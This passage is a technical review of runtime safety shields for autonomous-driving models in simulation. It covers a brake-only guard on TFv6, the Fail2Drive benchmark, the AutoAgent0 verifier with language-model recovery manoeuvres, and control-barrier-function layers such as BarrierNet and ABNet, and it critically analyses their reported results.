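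Radar is more reliable in CARLA than on a real road. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the simulated sensor produces no ghost detections from reflections or ground clutter, and measures speed towards or away from the car exactly. A real car that braked for every unexplained radar return in its path would probably make more false stops than the simulated car.

For an obstacle that is stationary or moving away, the rule requires roughly the RSS distance, without the term for acceleration during the delay. For an oncoming obstacle, it uses the closing speed. Suppose the car is travelling at 10 m/s, with an illustrative braking rate of 4 m/s² and delay of 0.2 seconds. The rule then requires 14.5 m for a stationary obstacle and 54 m for a car approaching at 10 m/s. It also blocks the throttle whenever an obstacle on the path isn't clearly pulling away, and has a separate emergency limit for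 very small gaps.

### From a distance to a brake command

The pedestrian and red-light rules convert the distance to a hazard into a safe speed, the highest speed from which the car can still stop in time. With a braking rate *a* and a distance *d*, from which the guard has already subtracted a buffer, this is

safe speed = √(2 × *a* × *d*)

The limit on the pedal command is then

limit = (safe speed − current speed) / *c*

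The constant *c* converts a difference in speed into a pedal command, and the guard keeps the result between −1 and 1.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out when the car is travelling at 10 m/s and has 10 m left after the buffer. The policy has not reacted and outputs a throttle of 0.4 and a steering value of 0.05. For illustration, let *a* be 4 m/s² and *c* be 5 m/s. The safe speed is 8.9 m/s, so the limit is (8.9 − 10)/5, or about −0.21. The guard replaces the throttle with a brake command of 0.21 and leaves the steering unchanged.

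The guard changes the agent's command to the nearest one the rules allow. This is simple because each rule limits either the pedals or the steering, so the guard can cap each number separately, using the strictest limit if several rules apply. It can therefore slow the car or reduce its steering, but it can't swerve around an obstacle or accelerate out of danger.

Choosing the nearest allowed command can also make the car brake too gently. If full braking slows the car at 8 m/s², another illustrative figure, a brake command of 0.21 slows it at only 1.7 m/s², less than half the rate used to calculate the safe speed. The command grows as the car gets closer, but with this rule alone, the car would still be travelling at about 5 m/s at the end of the 10 m. Full braking from the start would have stopped it in 6.3 m.

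This is the usual weakness of proportional control, which responds only once there is an error. A smaller *c* helps. With *c* at 1 m/s, the same state would trigger full braking. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues call the corrections "safe by construction" because every limit comes from a speed at which the car can still stop. But the car must first slow to that speed, and whether it does so in time depends on *c*, the buffer and the emergency limit. The shields that Prebet and colleagues tested avoid this problem by allowing a command only if braking at the next decision will still prevent a crash.

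The steering rule limits sideways acceleration, which grows with the square of the speed for a given steering angle. For a car with 2.8 m between its axles and a limit of 6 m/s², the largest permitted wheel angle is about 10 degrees at 10 m/s and 2.4 degrees at 20 m/s. The permitted angle never falls below a set minimum, so the car can always steer a little.

### Familiar and unfamiliar hazards in Fail2Drive

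Most CARLA benchmarks test a model on the types of situation it trained on, so a good score may come from memorised patterns. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure how much a model depends on such patterns. It has 200 short routes, averaging 219 m, in 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road with the same traffic, but one contains a standard CARLA situation and the other changes that situation in a way that models have not seen in training.

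The 17 types of change include an animal crossing the road instead of a pedestrian, a car parked at an odd angle, and a construction site without its warning sign. Across seven learned models, the success rate was on average 22.8% lower, in relative terms, on the unfamiliar routes. One of the models, PlanT 2.0, had apparently learned to avoid cones rather than obstacles in general. Its score fell from 100 to 0 when the researchers removed the traffic cones from a construction site and left the large warning sign, even though the model receives the exact positions of objects from the simulator.

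Three types of scenario in the unfamiliar half of the benchmark have hazards that their familiar counterparts lack: a wall across the road, large objects that block it completely, and pedestrians walking along the lane. On the familiar routes in these pairs, the car only has to follow the road. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues describe the two halves as the same hazards with different objects and layouts, which is true of the animals and parked cars but not of these three types. A lower score on the unfamiliar half therefore partly reflects the additional hazards.

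The walls and blocked roads also suit a guard that can only brake, because the simulator removes these obstacles after 60 seconds and a car that stops and waits can then complete the route. The four models that Gerstenecker and colleagues analysed in detail all failed on the walls, most of which show a photograph of a road. If an obstacle blocks only the car's lane, however, the car must drive around it, and the guard cannot provide that path if the policy doesn't.

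### Fewer collisions and slower driving

Each version of TFv6 drove the Fail2Drive routes with three random seeds, for 300 runs in each half of the benchmark. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues also tested the guard on Bench2Drive, where the hazards are familiar.

| Test | Measure | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Success rate | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Fail2Drive, unfamiliar | Driving score | 79.5 | 80.0 |
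| Fail2Drive, familiar | Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% |
| Fail2Drive, familiar | Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 |
| Bench2Drive | Success rate | 99.0% | 94.8% |
| Bench2Drive | Driving score | 94.5 | 89 |

The next table shows how often particular infractions occurred. The counts are calculated from the published percentages, which all correspond to whole numbers of runs out of 300.

| Infraction | TFv6 | TFv6 with guard |
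|---|---|---|
| Collision with a pedestrian | 6.3% (19 runs) | 3.0% (9) |
| Collision with a fixed object | 15.0% (45) | 7.7% (23) |
| Collision with a vehicle | 4.7% (14) | 3.3% (10) |
| Driving below the minimum speed | 72.3% (217) | 92.0% (276) |

Fixed objects account for about 60% of the reduction in collisions. This fits the design, since the radar check can detect objects that the network does not recognise. In one of the paper's examples, the policy accelerates towards a wall with a picture of a road on it, and the guard stops the car. In another, the policy plans a path into the oncoming lane. The guard stops the car again but cannot provide another path, and the car runs out of time. Overall, timeouts rose by 5 to 8 percentage points.

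The results don't quite support Patiño Idarraga and colleagues' conclusion that the guard acts when the policy is about to make a mistake and stays inactive when the policy is right. On Bench2Drive, success fell by 4.2 percentage points, or about nine of the 220 routes, so the guard must have stopped or slowed the car on some routes that the policy could have completed. The paper does not report the number of interventions, which would show how often this happened.

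It also doesn't break the results down by rule or hazard type. Fail2Drive has five unfamiliar routes with walls. If TFv6 fails on these routes without the guard, as other models do, and completes all five with it, they alone would add five percentage points to the success rate, almost half of the improvement. Those stops would still count in the guard's favor, but the result would be weaker evidence of how well it handles other unfamiliar hazards.

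### A baseline from the public leaderboard

The table does not show that the Fail2Drive scores for unguarded TFv6 come from the benchmark's public leaderboard, while those for the guarded version come from the researchers' own runs. This weakens the comparison because anyone can submit results through the Fail2Drive project page, so the two sets of runs may differ in hardware or software settings.

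Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that both conditions used identical weights. This matters because TFv6 exists in several versions, whose success rates on Bench2Drive range from 79.5% to 86.8% depending on sensors and network size. Within most versions, separately trained copies differed by only a few points. The 10.6-point improvement is therefore larger than the expected variation between runs of the same version, but running both conditions on the same machines would have removed the remaining doubt.

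The Bench2Drive results also call for caution. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues report a success rate of 99.0% for TFv6 without the guard, whereas Nguyen and colleagues report 86.8% for their best version. Even the rule-based driver that TFv6 learned from, which reads the simulator's state, reached only 96.6%. The driving scores, 94.5 and 95.2, are close, so the two groups most likely counted success differently.

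The infraction figures suggest that the researchers did not also use a more lenient definition for their guarded runs on Fail2Drive. A more lenient definition would have made part of the improvement there an artefact. With the guard, 18.7% of the unfamiliar runs failed. The strict definition, which counts any collision or timeout as a failure, would give about the same rate, since the three kinds of collision add up to 14.0% and timeouts account for at least another 5% or so.

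Collisions fell by 12 percentage points in total and timeouts rose by 5 to 8, which would raise success by only 4 to 7 points, but the reported gain is 10.6. The guard may have prevented other failures, such as running red lights, and some of the runs that timed out may also have included a collision. Part of the difference could also come from the mixed baseline.

The collision counts are also small. If all the runs were independent, chance alone would produce the gap in fixed-object collisions about once in 200 experiments, the gap in pedestrian collisions about once in 15 to 20, and the gap in vehicle collisions nearly half the time. The paper's headline reduction of "up to 53%" is the drop in pedestrian collisions, from 19 runs to 9.

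The three seeds covered the same 100 routes, so the 300 runs are not fully independent. If they were, chance would produce the observed gap in success rate about once in 450 experiments. If every route had the same outcome with all three seeds, it would do so about once in 13. The true figure is probably between the two. The guard very likely reduced collisions with fixed objects and probably reduced those with pedestrians, but its effect on vehicle collisions is unclear.

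### Why the driving score barely moved

The success rate on unfamiliar routes rose by 10.6 points, but the driving score rose by only 0.5. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues see this as a flaw in the driving score, which they say does not distinguish a collision from a stalled car.

Each infraction multiplies the driving score by a penalty factor. According to Nguyen and colleagues, the factor is 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for a vehicle and 0.65 for a fixed object. Driving too slowly can reduce the score by a factor of up to 0.70.

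If an obstacle blocks the road halfway along a route, a car that hits it and still reaches the end scores 65, while a car that stops safely and never continues scores 50. The score is a poor measure of safety because a crash can earn more points than a cautious stop.

But this doesn't explain why the two measures changed so differently, because the success rate counts a permanent stop as a failure, just like a crash. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which tests other shields on Fail2Drive, reports that a timeout counts as a failure but driving below the minimum speed does not.

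The minimum-speed penalty is a more likely explanation. If every successful run earned the full 100 points, the driving score could never be lower than the success rate, but the guarded car has a driving score of 80.0 and a success rate of 81.3%. Some successful runs must have lost points for something that doesn't affect the success rate. The guarded car's driving score is also lower than its success rate on the familiar routes. This is true even of the rule-based driver that Gerstenecker and colleagues built to check that the routes are solvable, which scored 95.6 on the familiar routes with a success rate of 97.0%.

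Speed is the obvious candidate, since 92% of the guarded runs included a minimum-speed infraction. The published Fail2Drive scores appear to include the penalty for this infraction, although Fail2Drive follows Bench2Drive's evaluation rules, which Nguyen and colleagues say leave that penalty out of the driving score.

Suppose, as a rough estimate, that failed runs score 50 on average, with or without the guard. Successful runs would then have averaged about 92 points without the guard and 87 with it. If every successful run had scored 100, the overall driving score would have risen from about 85 without the guard to 91 with it. On this estimate, the guard improved the score by preventing failures, but slower driving cancelled most of the gain.

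Whether that is unfair depends on how much progress should count. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues want benchmarks to treat a cautious stop and a collision as different kinds of outcome. That would be an improvement, because people should not have to infer a car's safety from a score that mixes the two. But their preferred measure, the harmonic mean of the driving score and the success rate, also mixes them.

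The metric explains only some of the guard's drawbacks. The success rate ignores slow driving, yet it still fell with the guard on the familiar routes and on Bench2Drive. Guan and colleagues ask for separate figures for crashes, progress and interventions, which would be more informative than any combined score.

Some timeouts are also avoidable if the shield can find another way forward. AutoAgent0 can plan a manoeuvre around an obstacle after rejecting the policy's path, and with a stronger driving model than TFv6 it reached a success rate of 85.3% on the unfamiliar routes. *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets separate driving skills take over the steering or speed, for example to pass an obstacle and return to the lane. This raised the success rate of the AutoMoT driving model from 68.9% to 94.7% on 132 Fail2Drive routes, both familiar and unfamiliar, that had not been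 used in developing ROSE-Drive.

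## Seven runtime methods tried on the same driving model

The TFv6 guard could stop a car in front of an obstacle but not plan a way round it. AutoAgent0, published in October 2026, adds that ability. It leaves the driving model unchanged and checks the paths the model proposes. When it rejects them all, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) picks a manoeuvre to get the car moving again. On Fail2Drive, this raised the success rate of the SparseDriveV2 driving model from 63.4% to 83.4%. The paper also tests six other runtime methods (software that supervises a finished model while it drives), all of which lowered the success rate.

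None of the driving models in these experiments uses direct control. *SparseDriveV2* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that chooses its path from a fixed list. One version combines 1,024 path shapes with 256 speed profiles, which gives 262,144 candidates. The network narrows these to 20 shapes and 20 speed profiles, scores the 400 combinations and proposes the best one, which a PID controller then follows.

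The findings about what to do after a rejection should also apply to direct control, because a stopped car needs a way to start moving again regardless of what its policy outputs. The crash rates may not apply, since they partly reflect the tracking controller's errors.

### Scoring a proposed path

AutoAgent0 first builds its own description of the scene. SparseDriveV2 has six cameras, and AutoAgent0 adds a separate object detector with its own camera, two LiDARs and four radars. The researchers also trained extra modules to find pedestrians and static obstacles. If the detector reports an object that the LiDAR data don't support, or misses one that they show, the vision-language model can examine the camera image and decide whether to include the object. The lane map comes from the simulator. The additional sensors may account for part of any improvement over SparseDriveV2 alone.

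A rule-based verifier then scores each path, which covers the next four seconds. It adjusts the timing to what the car can do, with at most 3.5 m/s² of acceleration and 4 m/s² of braking, and calculates

score = collision × road × pedestrian × (5 × clearance + 5 × progress + 2 × lane) / 12

A path fails if any of the first three factors is 0. *Collision* is 0 if the path hits anything within the look-ahead period, *road* is 0 if it ends off the road, and *pedestrian* is 0 if it involves a close call with a pedestrian. Otherwise each is 1, except that *road* is 0.5 if the path ends on the hard shoulder. Among the other terms, a high value for one can make up for a low value for another. *Clearance* is 0 if the path involves a close call with anything, *progress* is the distance covered as a share of what the car would cover at 5 m/s, capped at 1, and *lane* is 0 if the path ends more than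 1.5 m from the centre of a lane. A path passes if it scores at least 0.43.

The look-ahead is 1.5 seconds for vehicles and fixed objects and 3 seconds for pedestrians, or the car's stopping time plus half a second if that is longer. At 10 m/s, with braking of 4 m/s², the look-ahead is 3 seconds for everything. With a half-second delay, the car needs 17.5 m to stop for a stationary obstacle. It would cover that distance in 1.75 seconds at that speed, so a 3-second look-ahead is long enough.

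Oddly, however, the weighting can make a slower path fail where a faster one passes. A path whose only fault is a close call with another vehicle scores 7/12, or 0.58, and passes. If the car averages only 2.5 m/s, *progress* drops to 0.5 and the score to 0.38, so the path fails. The verifier also checks the road and lane only at the end of the path, so it would miss a path that cuts across a pavement and returns to the road.

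### Choosing a way out

If no proposed path passes, the vision-language model, Claude Opus 5 by default, receives the route, the reasons for the rejection and images from the front camera. It picks one of 15 manoeuvres, which include waiting, creeping forward, reversing, changing lanes and borrowing the next lane to pass an obstacle. Ordinary software generates several versions of the chosen manoeuvre, with different speeds and sideways distances, and the verifier scores them. The car carries out the best one that passes. If none passes, the vision-language model receives the reasons and tries a different manoeuvre, up to a total of three attempts. If all three fail, the car brakes.

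In one test, a vehicle blocked the road and the car's first attempt to pass it on the right failed. The language model then had the car reverse to make room and try the right side again, and the car finished the route without a collision. In another case, the correct choice was to wait. The car stopped at one of Fail2Drive's walls with a picture of a road on it, then drove on once the simulator had removed the wall.

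### Fewer collisions without more completed routes

The researchers added the parts of AutoAgent0 to SparseDriveV2 one at a time and tested each version on all 200 Fail2Drive routes. Until they added recovery manoeuvres, the car braked whenever the verifier rejected every path.

| Version | Collisions per route | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 0.445 | 63.4% | 66.5 |
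| With the verifier | 0.095 | 60.0% | 69.1 |
| With better scene information | 0.050 | 74.0% | 76.0 |
| With recovery manoeuvres (full system) | 0.145 | 83.4% | 80.0 |
| Full system with exact scene information | 0.110 | 90.3% | 81.4 |

The verifier prevented almost four-fifths of the collisions, but the car completed no more routes than before. The success rate fell from 63.4% to 60.0%, a drop small enough to be chance. If the car had gone on to complete the route after most of the 70 prevented collisions (per 200 routes), the success rate would have risen by tens of percentage points. Instead, either the car mostly stopped and stayed there, or the verifier stopped it on other routes that it would have completed.

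Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues isolated the same effect in a much simpler CARLA test in *Synergistic Simplex* (2026). They recorded a driving model's commands on an empty road and replayed them with a parked obstacle in the lane, as if the model had failed to see it. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With a LiDAR-based safety layer that could only brake, the car never hit the obstacle but also never finished the route. The failure to finish is partly built into the test, which ended each run once the car had stopped.

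In another simulator, nuPlan, Bansal and colleagues passed the obstacle's position back to a planner that could use it. With this information, the planner sometimes changed lanes before the safety layer had to brake, so the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

With better scene information, AutoAgent0's verifier missed fewer real objects, which prevents collisions, and stopped the car less often for objects that weren't there, which lets it finish more routes. Success rose by 14 points. Bansal and colleagues found a similar benefit with an obstacle parked beside the car's lane, where it posed no danger. The car finished only one of ten runs with a safety layer that lacked lane positions, but seven when the layer used lane positions from the driving model.

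Recovery manoeuvres then raised AutoAgent0's success rate by another nine points but nearly tripled its collision rate, from 0.050 to 0.145, because a car that reverses or pulls into the next lane meets hazards that a stationary car mostly avoids. The full system still had a third as many collisions as SparseDriveV2 alone. With the manoeuvres, the verifier rejected every path and triggered a response 20 times per kilometre, down from 54, or about 4 times on a route of average length, down from 12. The manoeuvres therefore often resolved the problem instead of leaving it to recur.

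The collision rates are less certain than the success rates. The researchers state that their results average three runs per route unless they note otherwise. But all 11 collision rates they report for the 200 routes, one for each configuration, correspond to a whole number of collisions in 200 runs. With 600 runs, all 11 would do so by chance only about once in 180,000 times, so the collision rates most likely come from a single run per route. If so, collisions rose from 10 to 29 with recovery manoeuvres, an increase that chance would produce about once in 300 experiments if the collisions were independent. The decrease from 19 to 10 with better scene information could easily be chance.

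### Why the reasons for a rejection matter

In a further experiment, the researchers kept the verifier and the better scene information and varied only what happened after a rejection.

| Response to a rejection | Collisions per route | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0.050 | 74.0% |
| Random manoeuvre | 0.210 | 73.0% |
| Manoeuvre chosen by the language model | 0.125 | 77.0% |
| The same, with a search for the best speed and distance | 0.200 | 77.3% |
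| The same, with up to three attempts | 0.125 | 77.3% |
| The same, with the reasons for each rejection | 0.145 | 83.4% |

Choosing a random manoeuvre led to about four times as many collisions as braking, with no gain in success. Having the language model choose helped a little. Most of the improvement came from giving it the reasons for each rejection, which raised success by six points over the same number of attempts without them. A reason such as a vehicle on the left gives the model new information for its next attempt, whereas a model that receives the same input three times is unlikely to change its answer.

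In the table, there were still 0.200 collisions per route when the software searched for the best speed and distance, even though the verifier had approved each manoeuvre. The verifier predicts where other vehicles will go by assuming that their drivers keep the steering and pedals in their current positions, and it tolerates some close calls.

A stricter threshold reduces collisions but leaves the car stuck more often. On 34 of the routes, raising the threshold from 0.43 to 0.84 cut collisions from 2 to 0 but increased the number of runs that reached the time limit from 2 to 12. Between 0.40 and 0.45, the collision counts were 4, 2 and 5. This variation is probably noise, so the test provides little support for 0.43 in particular.

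### Exact scene information

Replacing AutoAgent0's scene description with the simulator's exact data raised the success rate from 83.4% to 90.3%, removing about two-fifths of the failures. The researchers conclude that perception is the main remaining bottleneck. It is clearly important, but the other three-fifths of the failures must have other causes, such as poor forecasts, a missing manoeuvre or tracking errors. The collision rate fell from 0.145 to 0.110, a difference that could be due to chance.

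Driving models also crash into things that they have detected. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) reports that DiffusionDrive, another path-planning model, had detected the other road user before 95.9% of its crashes in staged encounters. Gerstenecker and colleagues describe a similar case on Fail2Drive, in which TransFuser++ detected a vehicle blocking the road and still planned to drive on at full speed. A check that uses only the model's own detections could prevent many such crashes, because the error is in how the model plans after detecting the obstacle. But the check can respond only to what the model detects, so perception limits it more than these figures suggest.

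How much a driving model gains also depends on how good it already is. AutoAgent0 raised UniAD's average success rate from 32.0% to 69.0% and BridgeDrive's from 85.0% to 90.3%. BridgeDrive also supplied AutoAgent0's detector. On familiar routes, BridgeDrive's success rate stayed at about 95%, whereas the brake-only guard slightly lowered TFv6's. In the photorealistic NavSafe-∞ benchmark, SparseDriveV2's success rate rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the share of driving that met the benchmark's comfort limits fell from 93.4% to 76.0%.

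### Six other methods on 160 routes

For the comparison with other methods, the researchers calibrated one method on 40 routes and tested each method once on the remaining 160. All the methods supervised the same SparseDriveV2 network and used the same additional detector.

| Method | Success, familiar | Success, unfamiliar | Success, average | Driving score, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SparseDriveV2 alone | 75.0% | 52.5% | 63.8% | 66.7 |
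| RSS braking | 66.2% | 45.0% | 55.6% | 69.5 |
| Predictive control, speed only | 55.0% | 42.5% | 48.8% | 67.7 |
| Predictive control, speed and steering | 65.0% | 47.5% | 56.3% | 62.7 |
| Uncertainty monitor | 60.0% | 32.5% | 46.3% | 67.6 |
| AESOP | 52.5% | 45.0% | 48.8% | 51.0 |
| AESOP with AutoAgent0's manoeuvres | 62.5% | 60.0% | 61.3% | 62.6 |
| AutoAgent0 | 82.5% | 85.0% | 83.8% | 80.7 |

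Each method had 160 runs, so some of these differences are uncertain. RSS completed 13 fewer routes than SparseDriveV2 alone, a difference that would occur by chance in about one in seven experiments if the runs were independent. Speed-only predictive control, the uncertainty monitor and the first version of AESOP each completed 24 to 28 fewer, which is unlikely to be chance. AutoAgent0 completed 32 more, a gain that would occur by chance in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments.

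The researchers did not publish collision counts for this comparison, so we can't tell which method prevented the most crashes. RSS, speed-only control and the uncertainty monitor all raised the driving score slightly but lowered the success rate. This would be expected if they turned collisions into stops that ended in timeouts, since a timeout multiplies the score by 0.7 and hitting a vehicle multiplies it by 0.6.

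The RSS method brakes when the gap falls below the RSS distance. With the settings in the test, a car following another at 10 m/s needs a gap of almost 23 m. In practice, the method probably braked much later, because each of the six methods could replace the original path only with one that AutoAgent0's verifier scored higher. If the original path continues at 10 m/s and the verifier finds no fault with it, it scores 1. Braking to a stop at 4 m/s² covers 12.5 m and scores about 0.84 because of the lost progress, so the car doesn't brake. RSS could therefore act only once the verifier had also found a fault in the original path. In one run with animals crossing the road, RSS requested braking, but the original path had the higher score, and the car later hit them.

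The uncertainty monitor slows the car when SparseDriveV2's scores for its best 32 paths are too close together. Close scores are a poor sign of danger for a network with such a dense list of paths, because two nearly identical safe paths should get nearly identical scores. The network can also assign high confidence to a bad path. In one run, the warning did not last the three consecutive updates the monitor required, and the car hit a pedestrian.

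AESOP comes from *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024). A fast detector compares each scene with the robot's past experience. If the scene is unusual, a slower language model decides whether to continue or switch to one of several recovery plans. Sinha and colleagues tested the full method on quadrotors but only the anomaly detector in CARLA, so the AutoAgent0 team had to build the driving version. Their first version could only continue or stop. Half of the Fail2Drive routes are unusual by design, and the team suspects that the system intervened too often.

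Giving AESOP the 15 manoeuvres raised its success rate from 48.8% to 61.3%. It completed 48 unfamiliar routes, compared with 42 for SparseDriveV2 alone, though this difference could be chance. AESOP still fell far short of AutoAgent0, which also searches for the best speed and distance and tells the language model why a manoeuvre failed. The language models differed too, but this probably explains little of the gap, because AutoAgent0 had a success rate of 80.5% on the full set of routes with Qwen3.5-9B, which is from the same family as the model in the AESOP tests.

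### Predictive control with and without steering

Predictive control can keep a car both on its path and clear of obstacles. It finds the sequence of commands for the next few seconds that minimizes an objective function while avoiding obstacles, carries out the first part, then repeats the calculation. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) turned this method into a shield for learned policies, called a predictive safety filter.

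The speed-only version keeps SparseDriveV2's path and changes the car's speed along it. If something blocks the path, the car's only safe option is to stop. In one run, this version braked correctly and then stood still until time ran out, while AutoAgent0 passed the obstacle on the left.

The other version can also steer. It completed 12 more routes than the speed-only version, but its driving score was five points lower, so its other runs must have gone much worse. If successful runs averaged 90 with both versions, failed runs would have averaged about 47 with speed-only control and 27 with steering. The researchers suspect that unsafe swerves caused additional collisions, which is plausible but hard to confirm without collision counts. A car that swerves leaves the path it was already following, so unlike a car that only brakes, it depends on correct forecasts for everything beside it.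 Both versions assumed that other road users would keep a constant velocity.

The steering version was also restricted to lanes in the car's own direction. On a road with one lane each way, it would therefore remain stuck behind a stopped vehicle, because passing means using the oncoming lane. AutoAgent0's manoeuvres include passing in the oncoming lane, and its verifier accepts a path that ends in any driving lane.

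When neither version found a solution, the car braked. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that small departures from the model can make such a filter fail. They add a second calculation that always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works. The versions in the comparison lacked this kind of calculation, so their results are weak evidence of how well a full implementation would do.

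The same caution applies to the whole comparison, because the researchers adapted all six rival methods themselves, describe calibrating only the uncertainty monitor on separate routes, and used their own verifier to decide when a rival could act. The comparison is good evidence that a car needs a way forward after it stops, but weaker evidence that RSS or predictive control would perform this badly if their own developers had set them up.

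### Recovery decisions that take seconds

In a separate timing test, Claude Opus 5 took a median of 4.7 seconds to choose a recovery manoeuvre, and Qwen3.5-9B took 8.9 seconds. The simulator was paused while they chose. A real car travelling at 10 m/s would cover 47 m in 4.7 seconds. If it braked at 4 m/s² while it waited, it would stop after 2.5 seconds and then receive a manoeuvre based on images from before it had stopped. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not show that a car would be protected during such a delay, and that a real car would need a separate low-level safety system running continuously.

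The rest of the software was also too slow for a real car on the shared hardware they used. SparseDriveV2 was supposed to plan a new path every 0.05 seconds of simulated time, but the median plan took 0.4 seconds to compute.

AESOP's original design handles the language model's delay by using predictive control to keep the robot on a course from which every recovery plan remains possible, which usually means slowing down. In 500 simulated quadrotor flights, this method always reached the recovery area that the language model had chosen. A planner that prepared recovery plans but ignored the delay reached it in 23% of flights. AutoAgent0's tests on Fail2Drive could not show the benefit of handling the delay, because AutoAgent0's recovery decisions took no simulated time.

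## Barrier functions that limit steering and acceleration

A safety system that runs continuously must calculate many times a second how hard the car may accelerate or steer. A control barrier function gives this limit as a formula. Hegde and Bouroche used one to keep cars apart on a motorway, and other researchers have made one the last layer of a driving network, so that every command passes through it. In the main comparison of such networks, three never crashed. The other three passed the obstacle in fewer than 40% of runs, and two of them crashed in almost a quarter of runs when the camera images were noisy.

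### How fast the margin may shrink

A barrier function *h* measures a safety margin. It is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The margin may shrink, but only in proportion to what is left of it:

rate of change of *h* ≥ −α × *h*

The constant α is called the decay rate. With a decay rate of 0.5 per second, a 6 m margin may shrink at up to 3 m/s at first. After two seconds, at least 2.2 m is left. If exactly 2.2 m is left, the margin may shrink at 1.1 m/s at most, and it never reaches zero.

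For a car that follows another, a simple choice is

*h* = gap − τ × *v*

where *v* is the car's own speed and τ is the headway, the time the car should need to cover the gap. If the lead car travels at *u*, the gap changes at the rate *u* − *v*. An acceleration *a* changes the second term at the rate τ × *a*. The condition becomes

(*u* − *v*) − τ × *a* ≥ −α × (gap − τ × *v*)

and solving for the acceleration gives

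*a* ≤ [*u* − *v* + α × (gap − τ × *v*)] / τ

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 m behind one travelling at 15 m/s, with a headway of 1.2 seconds and a decay rate of 0.5 per second. The margin is 30 − 1.2 × 20 = 6 m, and the acceleration limit is (−5 + 3)/1.2, or about −1.7 m/s². The car has to brake at 1.7 m/s² or harder, although the gap is still larger than the minimum. With a decay rate of 1 per second, the limit would be +0.8 m/s², and the car could speed up.

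### Choosing between braking and steering

With one command and one limit, the shield only has to cap the acceleration. When the car can also steer, it has to divide the correction between two commands, and it does so by solving a small optimisation problem called a quadratic program. It minimises

*w* × (change in acceleration)² + (change in steering)²

while keeping every barrier condition satisfied. Each condition is a straight line through the plane of possible commands, with the allowed ones on one side, so a computer can find the nearest allowed point in well under a millisecond.

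For example, suppose the policy proposes neither braking nor steering, and the condition is that braking (in m/s²) plus 8 times the steering rate (in rad/s) must be at least 2. With *w* at 0.1, the car brakes at 0.27 m/s² and turns the wheels at 0.22 rad/s. With *w* at 0.001, changing the acceleration is barely penalized, so the car brakes at 1.9 m/s² and hardly steers. Whether the car swerves or stops can therefore depend on the value chosen for *w*.

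Steering brings a further complication. A common barrier function for an obstacle surrounds it with a disc:

*h* = (distance along the road)² + (sideways distance)² − (radius)²

This contains only positions. Its rate of change depends on the car's speed and heading, which the car cannot alter instantly. Acceleration and steering first appear in the second derivative, so the first-derivative condition has nothing to limit. The remedy is to apply the rule twice. Define a second margin, *h*₂ = rate of change of *h* + α₁ × *h*, and require that *h*₂ shrinks no faster than α₂ × *h*₂. As long as *h*₂ stays positive, *h* cannot fall faster than α₁ × *h*, so it stays positive too. Written out, the condition is

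second derivative of *h* + (α₁ + α₂) × first derivative of *h* + α₁ × α₂ × *h* ≥ 0

The disc formula multiplies sideways acceleration by the sideways distance to the disc's centre. If the car is heading straight for the centre, that distance is zero, so steering has no effect on the condition and only braking can satisfy it.

### BarrierNet and its estimates of the obstacle

*Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts this optimisation in a layer called BarrierNet, at the end of a network that drives from a front camera. From each image, the network estimates where the car and the obstacle are, proposes an acceleration and a steering rate, and sets the decay rates. BarrierNet then outputs the nearest command that its conditions allow. Training can pass errors back through the optimisation, so the network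 learns decay rates that suit the scene, whereas fixed rates tend to keep the car further from obstacles than necessary.

The researchers trained the network on about 400,000 images to imitate a predictive controller that was given all the positions. They tested it in VISTA, a simulator that generates new camera views from recordings of real drives. The crash rate was 0.53 without the barrier, 0.28 with it, and 0.03 when the barrier also received the obstacle's true position.

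Most of the remaining crashes therefore came from errors in the camera estimates. In the car-following formula, with a headway of 1.2 seconds and a decay rate of 0.5, overestimating the lead car's speed by 1 m/s raises the permitted acceleration by 0.8 m/s², and overestimating the gap by 1 m raises it by 0.4 m/s². In VISTA, errors in the obstacle's sideways position were the most harmful, because they can place the obstacle on the wrong side of the car, and the condition then pushes the car towards it.

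### Nine networks in VISTA

*ABNet* (Xiao, Wang and Rus, 2024) combines several barrier layers in one network. Each of its ten "heads" solves its own optimisation with its own proposed command and final decay rate, and the car carries out a weighted average of the results. Averaging is safe because each condition limits commands to one side of a straight line, so if all ten commands are on the allowed side, their average is too. When the heads have different decay rates, the average satisfies a condition with the averaged rate.

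The comparison covered nine networks, with 100 runs each past a parked car. Three had no barrier: a single network and two kinds of combined network. Three had earlier barrier layers: DFB (which has fixed decay rates), a single BarrierNet, and several BarrierNets merged statistically. The last three were versions of ABNet, including one whose heads used different parts of the image and one that combined the heads of the other two. The researchers then repeated the test with random noise of 50% of the image values.

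Each cell in the table gives the share of runs that ended in a crash, the share in which the car passed the obstacle, and the conservatism. Conservatism is the smallest value of *h* in a run, averaged over the runs. A large positive value means the car kept further away than it had to, and a negative value means the average run broke the barrier's rule that *h* must not fall below zero.

| Network | Normal images | Noisy images |
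|---|---|---|
| Single network, no barrier | 6%, 94%, −0.6 | 31%, 69%, −8.9 |
| Combined by dropout, no barrier | 8%, 92%, −2.2 | 28%, 72%, −8.1 |
| Combined as an ensemble, no barrier | 9%, 91%, −1.5 | 27%, 73%, −8.8 |
| DFB (fixed decay rates) | 4%, 39%, −0.8 | 1%, 37%, −0.3 |
| BarrierNet | 3%, 33%, −4.9 | 23%, 37%, −9.1 |
| Merged BarrierNets | 2%, 35%, −5.2 | 24%, 39%, −8.9 |
| ABNet | 0%, 100%, 6.1 | 0%, 100%, 8.3 |
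| ABNet, separate image regions | 0%, 100%, 8.1 | 0%, 100%, 7.0 |
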